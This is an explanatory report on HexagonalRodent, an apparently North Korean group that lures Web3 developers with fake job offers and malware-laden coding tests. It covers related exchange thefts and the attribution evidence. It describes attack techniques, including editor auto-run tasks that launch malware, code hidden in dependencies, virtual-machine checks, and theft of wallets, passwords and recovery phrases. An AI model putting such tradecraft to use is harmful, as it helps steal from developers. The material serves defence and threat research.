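# HexagonalRodent: North Korea-linked hackers' use of AI to steal cryptocurrency in 2026

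## Background: North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and fake job offers

HexagonalRodent is a hacking group that steals cryptocurrency from software developers. The security company Expel judges that it works for the North Korean state. Marcus Hutchins, a principal threat researcher at Expel, named the group and described its methods in *Inside Lazarus* on 22 April 2026. Its members offer fake, well-paid jobs, mostly to Web3 developers (programmers who build software on blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record who owns which cryptocurrency), and then send applicants a programming task with malware hidden in the project files. Hutchins counted 2,726 infected computers and 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets whose details the group had copied, with up to $12 million in the wallets it logged in the first three months of 2026. He also found that the group relied heavily on commercial AI tools,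 including ChatGPT and the AI code editor Cursor. Hutchins, who founded the security blog MalwareTech, became known in 2017 when he registered a web domain that halted the spread of WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun links WannaCry in part to Lazarus Group, a name that journalists often use for North Korean state hackers in general.

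### Wallets and keys

A cryptocurrency wallet is a program or small device that holds two keys. The public key identifies the wallet and lets anyone see its balance, which is recorded on the blockchain, not in the wallet. The private key is the only means of spending that balance.

If a developer has $3,000 in a wallet, a thief who copies only the public key can see the balance and any transfers, but needs the private key to move the money. With the private key, the thief can sign a transfer to their own wallet. The network accepts it as if the owner had signed it, and no bank can reverse it. Wallet programs commonly encrypt the private key with a password, so the thief may need that too, which is one reason malware of this sort also collects saved passwords.

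Some developers use a hardware wallet, a separate device that keeps the private key off the computer (Hutchins calls it a hardware token). A thief who fully controls the developer's laptop can read every file and record everything typed, but can get only the public key. The device signs transfers itself, and only when the owner approves them. Hutchins concluded that attackers would be unlikely to drain such a wallet even with lasting access to its owner's computer.

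Thieves still have two other ways to steal the funds. One is to find the wallet's recovery phrase, a list of words from which anyone can rebuild the private key. Wallets usually come with one, and some owners save it in a file. Microsoft has seen North Korean attackers search developers' computers for these phrases. The other is to get the owner to approve the wrong transfer, which is how thieves emptied a wallet of the exchange Bybit in 2025.

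The $12 million in Hutchins's report refers to wallets whose public keys the group had copied. He could not establish how many of the wallets' private keys it also had.

### Why a sanctioned state steals cryptocurrency

Very few governments steal money from foreigners. Hutchins's explanation is that almost any state would lose far more from the resulting sanctions than it could steal, whereas North Korea is already sanctioned so heavily that other countries have little left to threaten it with. Ordinary dollar payments pass through banks that enforce sanctions, but no central institution has to approve a blockchain transfer. The Belfer Center's *North Korean Cryptocurrency Operations* gives this decentralisation as a reason why the cryptocurrency market suits a heavily sanctioned country. According to *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, from the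 Washington think tank CSIS, UN sanctions have also squeezed North Korea's traditional sources of foreign currency and pushed it towards earning money online.

Much of the money goes to weapons. The Belfer Center's *Cybercriminal Statecraft* says it funds the ballistic missile and nuclear programmes, along with banned technology, luxury goods for the elite in Pyongyang and the hacking programme itself. According to NK Insider's *North Korea’s new cybercriminals*, the US Treasury has told Congress that North Korean thieves have taken billions of dollars in digital assets and that such schemes fund the weapons programmes. The share of the weapons budget this covers is less clear. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser in the Biden administration, said that cybercrime paid for half of the missile programme, according to NK News' *Cybercrime funds half of North Korea’s missile program,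 US official says*; a year earlier she had said up to a third. DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* puts the share at up to 40 percent for weapons of mass destruction as a whole. These figures are outsiders' estimates of a secret budget, and they do not all measure the same thing.

Hutchins also cites an estimate that cybercrime brings in 3 to 7 percent of North Korea's GDP. He names no source, so the estimate can only be checked against other figures. World Finance reported, in an article republished by the R Street Institute, that North Korea took about $2 billion through cyberattacks between 2016 and 2019 and had an estimated GDP of $18 billion in 2019. That is roughly $500 million a year, or just under 3 percent of GDP. With the same GDP, Hutchins's range would be $540 million to $1.26 billion a year.

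The range of 3 to 7 percent looks plausible for an average year before the largest thefts, but too low for 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that North Korean hackers stole a record $2 billion in digital assets that year, which would be about 11 percent of an $18 billion economy. PC Gamer's *Research firm estimates that North Korean crypto hackers have already made off* cites a United Nations estimate of 13 percent. However, the state receives less than the hackers steal, because launderers take a cut and investigators freeze part of the money.

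### Thefts from exchanges

North Korean hackers steal the largest sums from exchanges, the companies where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. The FBI attributes the two biggest thefts on record to a North Korean group that it calls TraderTraitor. According to samczsun, this group almost exclusively targets exchanges and other companies with large reserves. It gets in by studying particular employees and deceiving them, and has not needed secret software flaws.

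Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept a large reserve in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. Several employees had to sign each transfer out of it, using a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Fortune, citing the FBI, reported that the attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's laptop and stole the developer's credentials. They then planted code in the website that targeted only Bybit's cold wallet. When Bybit's staff next went to move money between wallets, they signed what looked like a routine transfer but gave the attackers control of the wallet, according to samczsun. The attackers didn't need to steal the private keys. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates the theft to on or about 21 February 2025. The theft accounted for nearly three quarters of that year's record total.

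Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost about four times as much as Bybit in a theft that took minutes on 29 October 2026. The company puts its losses at around $6.3 billion. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, "the same actors" as in the Bybit case, according to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The US Secret Service made the same accusation. North Korea denies involvement, according to Radar Digital's *Binance restores 95% after US$ 6.3 billion hack* (2026).

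Only some details of how the thieves got in are public. Binance at first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop and later said it had found further points of entry. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers' tools had destroyed themselves and their traces along the way, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Some security experts suspect that AI helped the attackers choose and deceive their targets. Constantin (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed this, although the article's headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, suggests otherwise.

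Blockchains are public, so investigators began tracing the stolen money at once. The analysis firm Elliptic followed it through about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with a new wallet coming into use every 25 seconds. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), which also announced forfeiture proceedings for over $1.1 billion. The $2.9 billion is nearly half of what Binance lost. The North Korean state may not receive the full value of the rest. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen.

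These two cases dominate the statistics. The analysis firm Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026 to suspected North Korean hacks, and the Binance theft accounts for nearly half of that. It also attributes almost 90 percent of all losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. The average loss per attack it reports rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, though one theft of $6.3 billion will raise any average.

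### False employees and false employers

North Korea also earns money from technology jobs in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the IT worker scheme, in which North Koreans take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their pay to the state. samczsun traces the public record of the scheme to 2018, when the US Treasury sanctioned two front companies. CSIS estimates that the scheme earned $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024, which makes it a steadier source of income than stealing from exchanges.

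The scheme needs helpers abroad because employers normally post a laptop to a new employee's home. The North Koreans pay local people to receive the laptops and keep them running. The North Korean worker then operates the laptop remotely, and the company sees a connection from the expected country. Hutchins describes hosts with dozens of laptops in their homes. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker over such schemes.

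Most of these workers do the job and collect the salary, but some also steal. In one case, the Justice Department charged four North Koreans with posing as remote IT workers and stealing nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency from the companies that hired them.

In the other method, the North Koreans pose as recruiters, often for a cryptocurrency trading firm or an AI company. Researchers call this campaign Contagious Interview, and Microsoft dates it to at least December 2022. The attackers take a developer through what looks like a normal hiring process, with technical discussions, assignments and follow-up messages. At some point the candidate has to download and run code that infects their computer. The attackers want to steal whatever is on the machine, including wallets, passwords and credentials for an employer's systems, rather than earn a salary.

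HexagonalRodent works this way. Hutchins suspects that its members may have started out as fraudulent IT workers, but he found no evidence that the group still does such work.

Hackers who steal from exchanges also use fake job offers, so an offer alone does not show which kind of operation is under way. Before the theft from the online game Axie Infinity, TraderTraitor approached a senior engineer on LinkedIn, held a series of interviews and then sent an "offer" that contained the malware, according to samczsun. Constantin reported that Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber, speaking to Bloomberg about the Binance theft, called fake interviews with exchange engineers a common tactic. In a 2024 alert on this kind of deception, the FBI advised companies with access to large amounts of cryptocurrency to allow only approved programs to run on devices on their networks.

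The operations differ in what they do after infecting a computer. TraderTraitor uses the engineer's laptop to get into the company and may spend weeks on one target. HexagonalRodent approaches many developers at once and takes what it finds on each machine. Hutchins did not see the group try to move from an infected computer into the rest of a company's network.

Even if the group had emptied every wallet behind the $12 million figure, it would have stolen only about one five-hundredth as much as was taken in the Binance theft. Hutchins says the work still pays because many small Web3 projects and private investors hold significant sums without the means to protect them, while exchanges hold the most money but also have the best security.

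## How the fake job offers led to infected computers

HexagonalRodent's method only works if the victim runs the malware. A job application gives developers a reason to run it, because applicants for programming jobs expect to receive code from strangers. Hutchins described the group's routine in enough detail to show how it would work on an invented applicant, Lena, a Web3 developer who has lost her job and keeps some savings in a wallet program on her laptop.

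### From the first message to the stolen passwords

Lena gets a LinkedIn message from a recruiter about a well-paid job. Hutchins found that the group strongly preferred to approach developers directly like this, although it also posted fake openings on career sites.

Operators in the wider Contagious Interview campaign also contact people through gig-work and freelance sites, according to *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026). They often impersonate real companies and have used recruiting services, according to *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026). In September 2026, security agencies from the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia issued a joint warning about the campaign under the name WaterPlum. The agencies count more than 30,000 infected devices in over 100 countries,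 about eleven times as many as Hutchins attributes to HexagonalRodent.

Lena replies with her CV, and the recruiter asks her to do a coding test at home, as many real employers do. The applicant receives a small software project, fixes its bugs, adds a feature or reviews the code, and hands in the result. The project can also look relevant to the job. In a case from August 2025, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, found that attackers in the wider campaign had adapted a chess platform where players bet cryptocurrency on their games.

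Lena opens the project folder in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The editor can run a project's routine tasks automatically, and HexagonalRodent used this feature to start the malware as soon as the folder opened. She may see one warning, a prompt to confirm that she trusts the project's author. Microsoft found that this prompt appeared in similar attacks from the wider campaign, and that the malware started only if the user agreed. Someone who has already decided to take the test will probably agree.

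The group also hid malicious code in the program itself, in case an applicant used a different editor or had switched off the automatic tasks. This code would start when the applicant ran the program to test her work. A quick read of the project might not reveal such code. In the chess project, the attackers had put the malware in an add-on package that developers would download if they followed the installation instructions, and the code passed through several files before it reached the malware. Cisco Talos thought an unsuspecting engineer would find the malware quite difficult to discover.

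The malware now runs in the background, copying data from Lena's wallets and the passwords saved in her browser and her computer's password store. It sends everything to a command-and-control server, a computer that attackers use to direct malware and collect what it steals. Members of the group can then search the stolen data on the server and download what they want.

The attackers can also search a victim's computer manually. Hutchins found web pages that let the group's members watch the victim's screen, control the mouse and keyboard, and browse files. They could use this access to find a recovery phrase saved in an old text file.

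### What the three malware families do

HexagonalRodent uses BeaverTail, OtterCookie and InvisibleFerret. Several North Korean groups have their own versions of each, so finding one on a computer does not show which group put it there.

BeaverTail mainly steals passwords and data from wallet programs that run inside a browser. It takes passwords from most web browsers, the password stores built into macOS and Linux, and the password manager 1Password. Cisco Talos dates it to at least May 2023, when it was a fairly small program for downloading other malware. Its developers wrote it in JavaScript for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, so the same code works on Windows, macOS and Linux. This suits attackers who don't know what kind of computer an applicant owns.

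OtterCookie, which also runs on Node.js, has been in use since about September 2024. At first it mostly let attackers run commands remotely on a victim's computer. Over the following year its developers added ways to steal files, wallet data and whatever the victim copies to the clipboard, which can include passwords and recovery phrases. A version from August 2025 could record keystrokes and take a screenshot every four seconds, according to Cisco Talos. OtterCookie also checks whether it is on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers use to study malware, which helps the attackers tell a researcher's test from a real victim.

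InvisibleFerret gives attackers another way to control the computer. Hutchins says it only lets them type commands on the victim's machine. Cisco Talos describes it as a set of modules that can also steal data, possibly because the groups use different versions. Microsoft usually sees it later in an attack, when the attackers already have access and want to keep it. BeaverTail used to install it in most cases, but OtterCookie often does in more recent attacks.

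InvisibleFerret needs the programming language Python, which most Windows computers lack, so BeaverTail's developers added a step that installs it. The newer parts of OtterCookie do much of what InvisibleFerret does, but in JavaScript. Cisco Talos suggests that this may let the attackers do without Python.

Hutchins estimates that the features of BeaverTail and OtterCookie now overlap almost 100 percent, so he was puzzled to find both in the same coding test. At first he thought it was a mistake, and that North Korean teams might be passing test projects to one another and one team had forgotten to remove its own malware. He then learned from an outside source, which he does not name, that HexagonalRodent itself was operating the OtterCookie control pages he had found, which made a mix-up between groups less likely. He now guesses that the attackers included both for redundancy, so that if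 someone finds and removes one infection, the other may survive.

The history of the two programs may partly explain why the hackers sent both. The programs first did different things, but their functions later overlapped, and in the August 2025 case Cisco Talos found code from both combined in a single file. A group that already used the two together might have kept sending both out of habit.

### Front companies

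Lena might instead have found the job herself on a site that lists Web3 vacancies. The advertisement would have sent her to the company's website to submit her CV. A member of the group would then have emailed her from a company address and asked her to take the coding test.

If Lena looked the company up first, she would find a professional website (which the group built with AI tools), a LinkedIn page, and profiles of employees and sometimes a whole leadership team. Hutchins found that the group had made up these executives and given them AI-generated portraits or photographs stolen from real people's social media. In one case it registered a company in Mexico, so an applicant who checked the official register there would have found a real entry.

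Hutchins attributes one fake company, CodePointLab, to HexagonalRodent because its website shared a server with the group's malware controls. He could not confirm who was behind another, AI Health Chains, although its coding tests contained both BeaverTail and OtterCookie.

Hutchins suspects that front companies have a much higher success rate than unsolicited LinkedIn messages, but he gives no infection rates for either method. His suspicion seems plausible, since applicants make the first move and have a company to look up. A front company takes more work to create than a fake recruiter, who needs only one convincing profile. It needs a website, staff and job advertisements that are consistent with one another, and a single applicant who finds the malware and warns others can make all of them useless. Several people who used AI models to check their coding tests had already found malware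 and publicly exposed the group's invented recruiters.

Other North Korean operators have also set up fake companies. The security company Silent Push had earlier reported on fake cryptocurrency firms such as BlockNovas LLC, according to Hackread's *NK Hackers’ Famous Chollima Use BeaverTail, OtterCookie Malware in Job Scam*. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tracked a more elaborate operation that used one company name after another, including Genusix Labs and Keras Labs, and also impersonated a real company, Kuru Labs.

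An Indicator reporter got as far as a video interview for a software engineering job there. The reporter had no engineering experience, and their LinkedIn profile described a journalist who investigates online deception. Neither seemed to matter to the two men on the call, who said there would be a live coding exercise. When other candidates did that exercise, the malware stole their passwords and wallets.

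The hackers recruited freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh, paid them in cryptocurrency and gave them scripts. The freelancers interviewed candidates, kept track of them and answered questions from suspicious ones. They may not have known they were part of a hacking operation. Their boss never appeared on camera or joined a call. Google's threat researchers found overlaps between the operation and a North Korean group they call UNC5975.

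Indicator showed some of its material to Hutchins, who considered the operation almost certainly North Korean. He was surprised by the effort and said he would not have expected a whole system of interviews to raise the infection rate. Indicator's findings don't tie the operation to HexagonalRodent, but they suggest that at least one other group considers front companies worthwhile.

### Why the group chose individual developers

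Few people except developers would run an unknown program as part of a job application. Developers who work on Web3 projects are also more likely than most people to own cryptocurrency. The computers in Hutchins's data held an average of almost ten wallets each.

The group wants victims with a fair amount of money and little protection. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* gives the example of a developer who works alone and has $400,000 in a software wallet. Such a developer may have no security software beyond what came with the laptop, and nobody to ask about a strange project file.

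Beyond that, the group does not seem choosy, and Hutchins calls it opportunistic. It can send many messages because each attempt takes few resources, and it does not need to know in advance which applicants are rich.

Hutchins thinks the weak job market has helped the hackers. Technology companies have repeatedly laid off staff over four years, and some developers now apply for hundreds of jobs without getting a reply. He expects such people to be less careful when an offer arrives. The US job market was weak in August 2025, when employers added 22,000 jobs, down from 142,000 a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). But those figures cover the whole economy, and nobody has measured whether unemployed developers fall for fake offers more often than employed ones.

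Reuters found that fake offers had become so common in the cryptocurrency industry that job applicants regularly screened recruiters for links to North Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Report says North Korea is also posting fake jobs to steal crypto*. That might explain why the group uses front companies, since applicants who check recruiters are harder to fool with a single LinkedIn profile.

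Layoffs may have affected the North Koreans too. Hutchins suggests that a shortage of remote jobs has hurt the IT worker scheme and pushed the state towards other sources of income. He has no direct evidence, but such a move would not be difficult. Starks reported that the agencies behind the WaterPlum warning found that some of the campaign's operators also work as fraudulent IT workers.

### Employers' networks

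Some applicants take their coding tests on a work computer, which could give an attacker a way into the employer's network. Hutchins found a few such cases where the employer's security software at first raised no alarm. He did not see HexagonalRodent try to spread from these computers, although he thinks it may use other credentials it happens to find. Expel could easily have missed attempts at companies that are not its customers.

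DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) describes the wider campaign very differently. It reports that attackers use a developer's stolen credentials to enter the employer's code repositories and cloud accounts, often within minutes. The company names no victims and supports its claim about speed with a comparison to Muddled Libra, a different hacking group. Both accounts could be right, because Contagious Interview includes several groups and Hutchins was describing only one.

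In the chess case, Cisco Talos found the malware on a computer at an organisation headquartered in Sri Lanka, but did not think the attackers had meant to target the organisation. An employee had probably accepted a fake job offer, most likely through the freelance marketplace Fiverr.

### The fast-draft compromise

In March 2026, HexagonalRodent appears to have used one developer's access to reach many others. The case involved fast-draft, an add-on for code editors that developers can download from a public catalogue called Open VSX. Someone had published versions of it that contained malware. In a supply chain attack like this, victims get the malware through software they already trust, so it can reach developers who are not looking for a job.

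Silva's analysis for the security company Aikido, *fast-draft Open VSX Extension Compromised by BlokTrooper* (2026), found malware in four releases of the extension. Once installed, these releases downloaded further programs that gave the attackers remote control of the computer, stole browser passwords, files and wallet data, and monitored the clipboard. The catalogue showed 26,594 downloads by 17 March, but that figure covers all versions, including clean ones, so it is not a count of victims.

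The malware appeared, was missing from at least one later version, came back, and was missing again from the newest versions. Silva argued that a developer who had decided to spread malware would have kept it in until someone noticed. The pattern looked more like two people publishing under one name, the real developer and someone who had stolen the means to publish. Silva warned the developer on 12 March and had received no reply by 17 March. The compromise became public on 18 March.

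Silva did not link the attack to North Korea, but Hutchins did because he recognised the command-and-control server. He had attributed both the server and this variant of OtterCookie to HexagonalRodent before the attack came to light. He also confirmed that on 9 March OtterCookie had infected a user with the same full name as the extension's developer.

The infected user and the extension's developer could be different people with the same name, but that seems unlikely because the same malware appeared on the user's computer and in the extension within days. If they are the same person, the group could have stolen the credentials for publishing the extension from the infected computer. Hutchins thinks the group may have searched the passwords it had already collected for anything that would help spread its malware, but he cannot rule out that it targeted this developer on purpose. He had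 not seen the group carry out a supply chain attack before, which is at least as consistent with a chance find as with a plan.

The explanation depends on when the malicious releases came out, and neither researcher gives the dates. At least one must have been out by 12 March, when Silva sent the warning, so the group would have had about three days after the infection to find the credentials and publish the release, which is enough time. But if the first malicious release came out before 9 March, the infection on that day cannot be how the group got in.

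## How Expel traced the group and linked it to North Korea

In October 2025, BeaverTail infected a computer on an Expel customer's network. Expel's researchers investigated the command-and-control servers behind the infection and found that the attackers ran much of their operation through web pages, which Hutchins calls panels. Most of what he knows about the group's organisation comes from these panels and from a database the group later left exposed.

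### From one infection to a set of control panels

The first panel was on a file server that the attackers had left open to the internet. The group used the panel to search and download stolen passwords. Hutchins studied how it exchanged data with infected computers and concluded that it belonged to BeaverTail.

Expel's researchers could examine the panels without a password because part of a web application usually runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone who loads the site can read it. This part contains the layout of the pages, often including those that appear only after a login. A server usually stores and processes the data, so the researchers worked out what data the panels needed, wrote a substitute server and filled it with invented victims, such as a computer called TEST-PC. The screenshots in Hutchins's report show these invented victims, so they are good evidence of what the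 software could do, but not of how often the group used it or against whom.

Expel then built tools to find more servers and spent several weeks cataloguing those connected with BeaverTail, OtterCookie and InvisibleFerret. Because several North Korean groups use this malware, Hutchins had to separate HexagonalRodent's servers from the rest, which he did partly by reverse-engineering the malware. He does not give his criteria, so outsiders cannot repeat the sorting.

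The search turned up the panels for controlling victims' computers and browsing their files. At first Hutchins saw no obvious link to HexagonalRodent, because the code pointed to servers he did not know and the file-browsing panel communicated like OtterCookie rather than BeaverTail. He linked the panels to the group only after an outside source told him who was using them.

### A panel that could not spend money

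The last panel puzzled Hutchins because it listed cryptocurrency wallets and their balances but held no private keys and gave users no way to move money.

Suppose a member of team 8 had sent Lena, the invented applicant, her coding test. A team number would have been built into the test's malware, along with an identifier that Hutchins thinks stands for the member. Once the malware had copied the details of Lena's wallets, the panel would have listed the wallets on that member's page, grouped under her laptop's name, with an initial and a current balance for each. If a balance had fallen from $3,000 to zero, a manager could see that the money was gone but not who had taken it.

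The panel accepted usernames made up of the word "team" and the team's number, so each team could have only one login. A team login showed only that team's members, while a user called "admin" saw the members of all teams.

Hutchins concluded that team leaders used the panel to track their members' results and that a senior manager used it to compare all the teams. Other researchers have found timesheets and daily status reports in North Korea's IT worker scheme, so such supervision would not be unusual.

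His reading fits the design well, but the panel may have had another use. If the group kept the private keys in a different system, whoever emptied the wallets could have used the list of balances to find the ones with the most money.

### Six teams and 31 identifiers

During the investigation, a configuration mistake exposed the tracker's database, and Expel obtained the raw data. The wallet figures Hutchins published from it run to 31 March 2026, about three weeks before his report came out.

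Each wallet in the database had a team number and an identifier. Hutchins counted six team numbers (6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 101) and 31 identifiers. They match the values Expel had seen in malware from the group's coding tests, so the database is not the only evidence for separate teams.

Reading these numbers as "31 operators in 6 teams" assumes that each identifier belongs to one person and that nobody has more than one, which Hutchins says he is not certain of. The tracker's design supports the assumption, since it divides each team into members and gives each member a page. If the assumption is correct, the teams have about five people each, and each person's campaigns infected an average of 88 computers.

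However, the identifiers may stand for campaigns rather than people, and Hutchins calls them campaign IDs. An operator who recruited for two fake companies might use a separate identifier for each to see which worked better. If every operator did this, there would be only about 15 of them. Several people might also share an identifier, just as each team shares a login. The group's managers and malware developers might not have identifiers at all, so the group could have more than 31 staff even if it had fewer than 31 operators.

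Such counts can be misleading. Live Bitcoin News reported on leaked data about a different North Korean operation, in which a team of six IT workers shared at least 31 fake identities. Both numbers happen to match Expel's. Counting each identity as a person would have overestimated the team's size about fivefold.

Some press coverage left out Hutchins's caveat. The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon 12 million from crypto users* reported as fact that the campaign "is split among 31 hackers on six different teams". It cited internal documents, but Hutchins inferred the number of hackers from the database.

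The team numbers start at 6. Hutchins found a reference to a team 4 in the tracker's code, but no sign of it in the data or in the group's campaigns. He confirmed that teams 2 and 3 exist and share no servers with HexagonalRodent. His leading theory is that some of the earlier teams split off and started their own operations. He believes one of them is behind a more sophisticated version of BeaverTail, which stores parts of the malware on a blockchain, where investigators cannot simply delete them.

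This would explain both the missing numbers and the separate servers. But a larger organisation might have numbered all its teams from the start and given some of them their own servers, in which case nobody split off. Team 4 might have closed, or the programmer might have typed its number into the code as a test. The jump from 10 to 101 also suggests that the teams were not simply numbered in the order they formed.

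### The case that the group works for North Korea

Hutchins has high confidence that the North Korean state sponsors HexagonalRodent. His published evidence comes down to four premises:

1. The group uses BeaverTail, OtterCookie and InvisibleFerret, which researchers widely attribute to North Korea.
2. Its malware, servers and panels fit together as one operation, which resembles other North Korean campaigns.
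3. An outside source confirmed that the group uses the OtterCookie panels.
4. Money from at least 13 of the wallets eventually reached a known North Korean address on the Ethereum blockchain.

The malware is good evidence of a North Korean connection only if other hackers don't use it. Every applicant who downloads an infected coding test receives a copy, which another criminal could reuse. But that criminal would also need working servers and panels to receive the stolen data, and HexagonalRodent had a full set. A copycat therefore seems unlikely, though the malware alone cannot rule one out.

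The malware is much weaker evidence of which North Korean group is responsible. Hutchins told the groups apart by differences in their versions of it. But Google Cloud has described North Korean groups as sharing tools and targets, and has said their operations changed markedly from 2020. If one team can borrow another's malware, even a distinctive variant may not identify its user for long.

The servers mainly show which activities are connected. For instance, a shared server tied the front company CodePointLab to the group, but it does not reveal the operators' nationality. Internet addresses rarely reveal it either. North Korea's national network has only 1,024 addresses, according to Trend Micro, so its hackers often work from abroad or use services that hide their location.

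A shared address can also mislead investigators about which North Koreans they are watching. Kudelski Security's *Inside the cyber infrastructure behind DPRK fake IT worker operations* describes IT workers and hackers who sometimes reach the internet through the same exit points. Two operations with no staff in common might therefore appear to come from the same place.

Hutchins calls the outside source credible and says it confirmed with high certainty that HexagonalRodent used the OtterCookie panels. He does not name the source or describe its evidence, so readers have to trust his judgment. The source's information helps show that the panels belonged to HexagonalRodent, but it is not evidence that the group is part of North Korea's operations. Even if the source were wrong, the values inside the group's malware would still link the tracker to HexagonalRodent.

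The stolen money is the most direct link to North Korea, and that link doesn't depend on who wrote the malware. But Hutchins doesn't say who identified the address as North Korean, or how, and he doesn't know whether only this campaign used it. Another North Korean group might also have infected some of the same developers and taken their money first. The thieves would then still be North Korean, but the link to HexagonalRodent would be weaker.

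If the hackers are North Korean, they are probably state-sponsored, because few North Koreans have internet access and the state controls who gets it. Dozens of people, or even 15, would be unlikely to run such an operation for months without official approval.

The combined evidence supports Hutchins's high confidence in the North Korean link. Criminals without such a link would have had to obtain three North Korean malware families, copy the fake job interviews and send stolen money to a North Korean address. Still, much of the case rests on material that only Expel and its source have seen.

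Hutchins is somewhat less sure where the group belongs within North Korea. He has medium-high confidence that it is part of Famous Chollima, the security company CrowdStrike's name for a larger cluster that includes both fraudulent IT workers and several groups that steal cryptocurrency with malware. HexagonalRodent's methods match those of the malware groups, but Hutchins cannot fully check the match because CrowdStrike keeps much of its evidence private.

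### Why the same hackers have several names

Security companies name hacking groups based on their own evidence, much of it from their customers' computers. They cannot see how North Korea organises its staff, so they sort attacks by motive, method and tools.

Two companies investigating the same hackers may use group names that cover different people. One might catch some of the hackers working in salaried jobs under false names, and use a single group name for both the recruiters and the employees. The other might see only the malware, so its group name would cover fewer people. If neither publishes its evidence, outsiders may wrongly treat the two group names as equivalent.

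This is why Hutchins added a new name, although he says he too finds the endless stream of them frustrating. He could not tell whether the group he was tracking was one another company had already named, and he thought it was only part of something larger. The *HexagonalRodent* entry in Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and hacking groups, lists no other names for the group and cites only Expel's report.

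Security companies name and divide the larger cluster differently. CrowdStrike groups the IT workers and the malware operators together as Famous Chollima. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* calls the IT workers PurpleDelta, while the company calls the hackers behind Contagious Interview PurpleBravo. Recorded Future links PurpleBravo to the three malware families that HexagonalRodent uses.

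Microsoft also uses separate names: Jasper Sleet, which overlaps with the IT workers in PurpleDelta, and Coral Sleet, which is closer to the malware campaign. Both appear in its October 2026 ranking of North Korean groups, as reported in IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Trend Micro calls the malware operators Void Dokkaebi, and the governments behind the September 2026 warning call them WaterPlum.

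Lists of aliases hide these differences, so it is safer to treat the names as overlapping than as synonyms. Eventus Security's *WaterPlum APT Targets Crypto Job Seekers Through ClickFake Interviews with OtterCandy Malware* lists Contagious Interview, Void Dokkaebi and UNC5267 as other names for Famous Chollima. But Recorded Future places UNC5267 with the IT workers, whom it tracks separately from Contagious Interview. Someone who relied on the Eventus list might apply a finding about salaried workers to HexagonalRodent, although Hutchins found no evidence that the group does such work.

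North Korea's reorganisations also make it harder to match hackers to a unit. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026) describes how the regime repeatedly merges, separates and renames its intelligence agencies. A company may therefore identify a unit correctly and find a year later that its staff have moved. Splitting the work between rival agencies also makes them compete for Kim Jong Un's favour and watch one another.

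"Lazarus", the name in the title of Expel's report, is the least specific of these names. According to samczsun, researchers coined narrower ones as journalists began using it for North Korean hacking in general. One was APT38, for a group that split from Lazarus around 2016 to focus on financial crime, first against banks and later against cryptocurrency companies.

Clifford and colleagues now divide what they call the Lazarus umbrella into six clusters. These include Famous Chollima and Jade Sleet, which is Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor, the group that the FBI blames for the Bybit theft. HexagonalRodent thus counts as Lazarus only in the broad sense that also covers the Bybit thieves. The title doesn't mean that Expel found HexagonalRodent and the Bybit thieves working together.

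### What governments say about WaterPlum

In the joint advisory of 18 September 2026, Japan's National Police Agency and the FBI assess that WaterPlum's hackers and some IT workers operate under the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, according to *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026). The department is part of the ruling Workers' Party and answers to its Central Committee. The other signatories were Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, Australia's cyber security centre and two German intelligence agencies.

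The agencies drew on investigations by Japanese police and the FBI and on information from private companies. Japanese police also dismantled a "laptop farm", where a local helper hosted computers for North Korean workers, for the first time in Japan.

The agencies found that some WaterPlum hackers also do IT work, and reported that the hackers and the IT workers had used the same internet addresses. According to Starks, both used them to reach laptop farms, find work through online platforms and apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. North Korean operations share exit points, so the addresses alone would not prove that the same people were involved. Their shared activities make the link stronger, because a hacker who only sends out infected coding tests has little reason to log in to a laptop farm.

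The two operations also benefit from each other's thefts. According to Greig, North Koreans got jobs elsewhere using identity documents stolen from victims. Fake recruiters can easily collect these documents because real employers also ask new staff for them.

Placing WaterPlum under a party department sets it apart from many better-known North Korean hackers. Clifford and colleagues place most of the groups they track under military intelligence, including, most likely, the unit from which TraderTraitor emerged. They list the Munitions Industry Department among the bodies that run IT worker units. Google Cloud's account of how the groups were organized before the pandemic also put the IT workers under the party and most of the hackers under military intelligence.

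If these accounts are right, WaterPlum grew out of, or alongside, the IT worker scheme. That would fit Hutchins's suspicion that HexagonalRodent's members began as fraudulent IT workers, and it might explain why their tracker resembles the systems that supervise such workers. The evidence is still indirect, because a department can run both kinds of operation without moving people between them.

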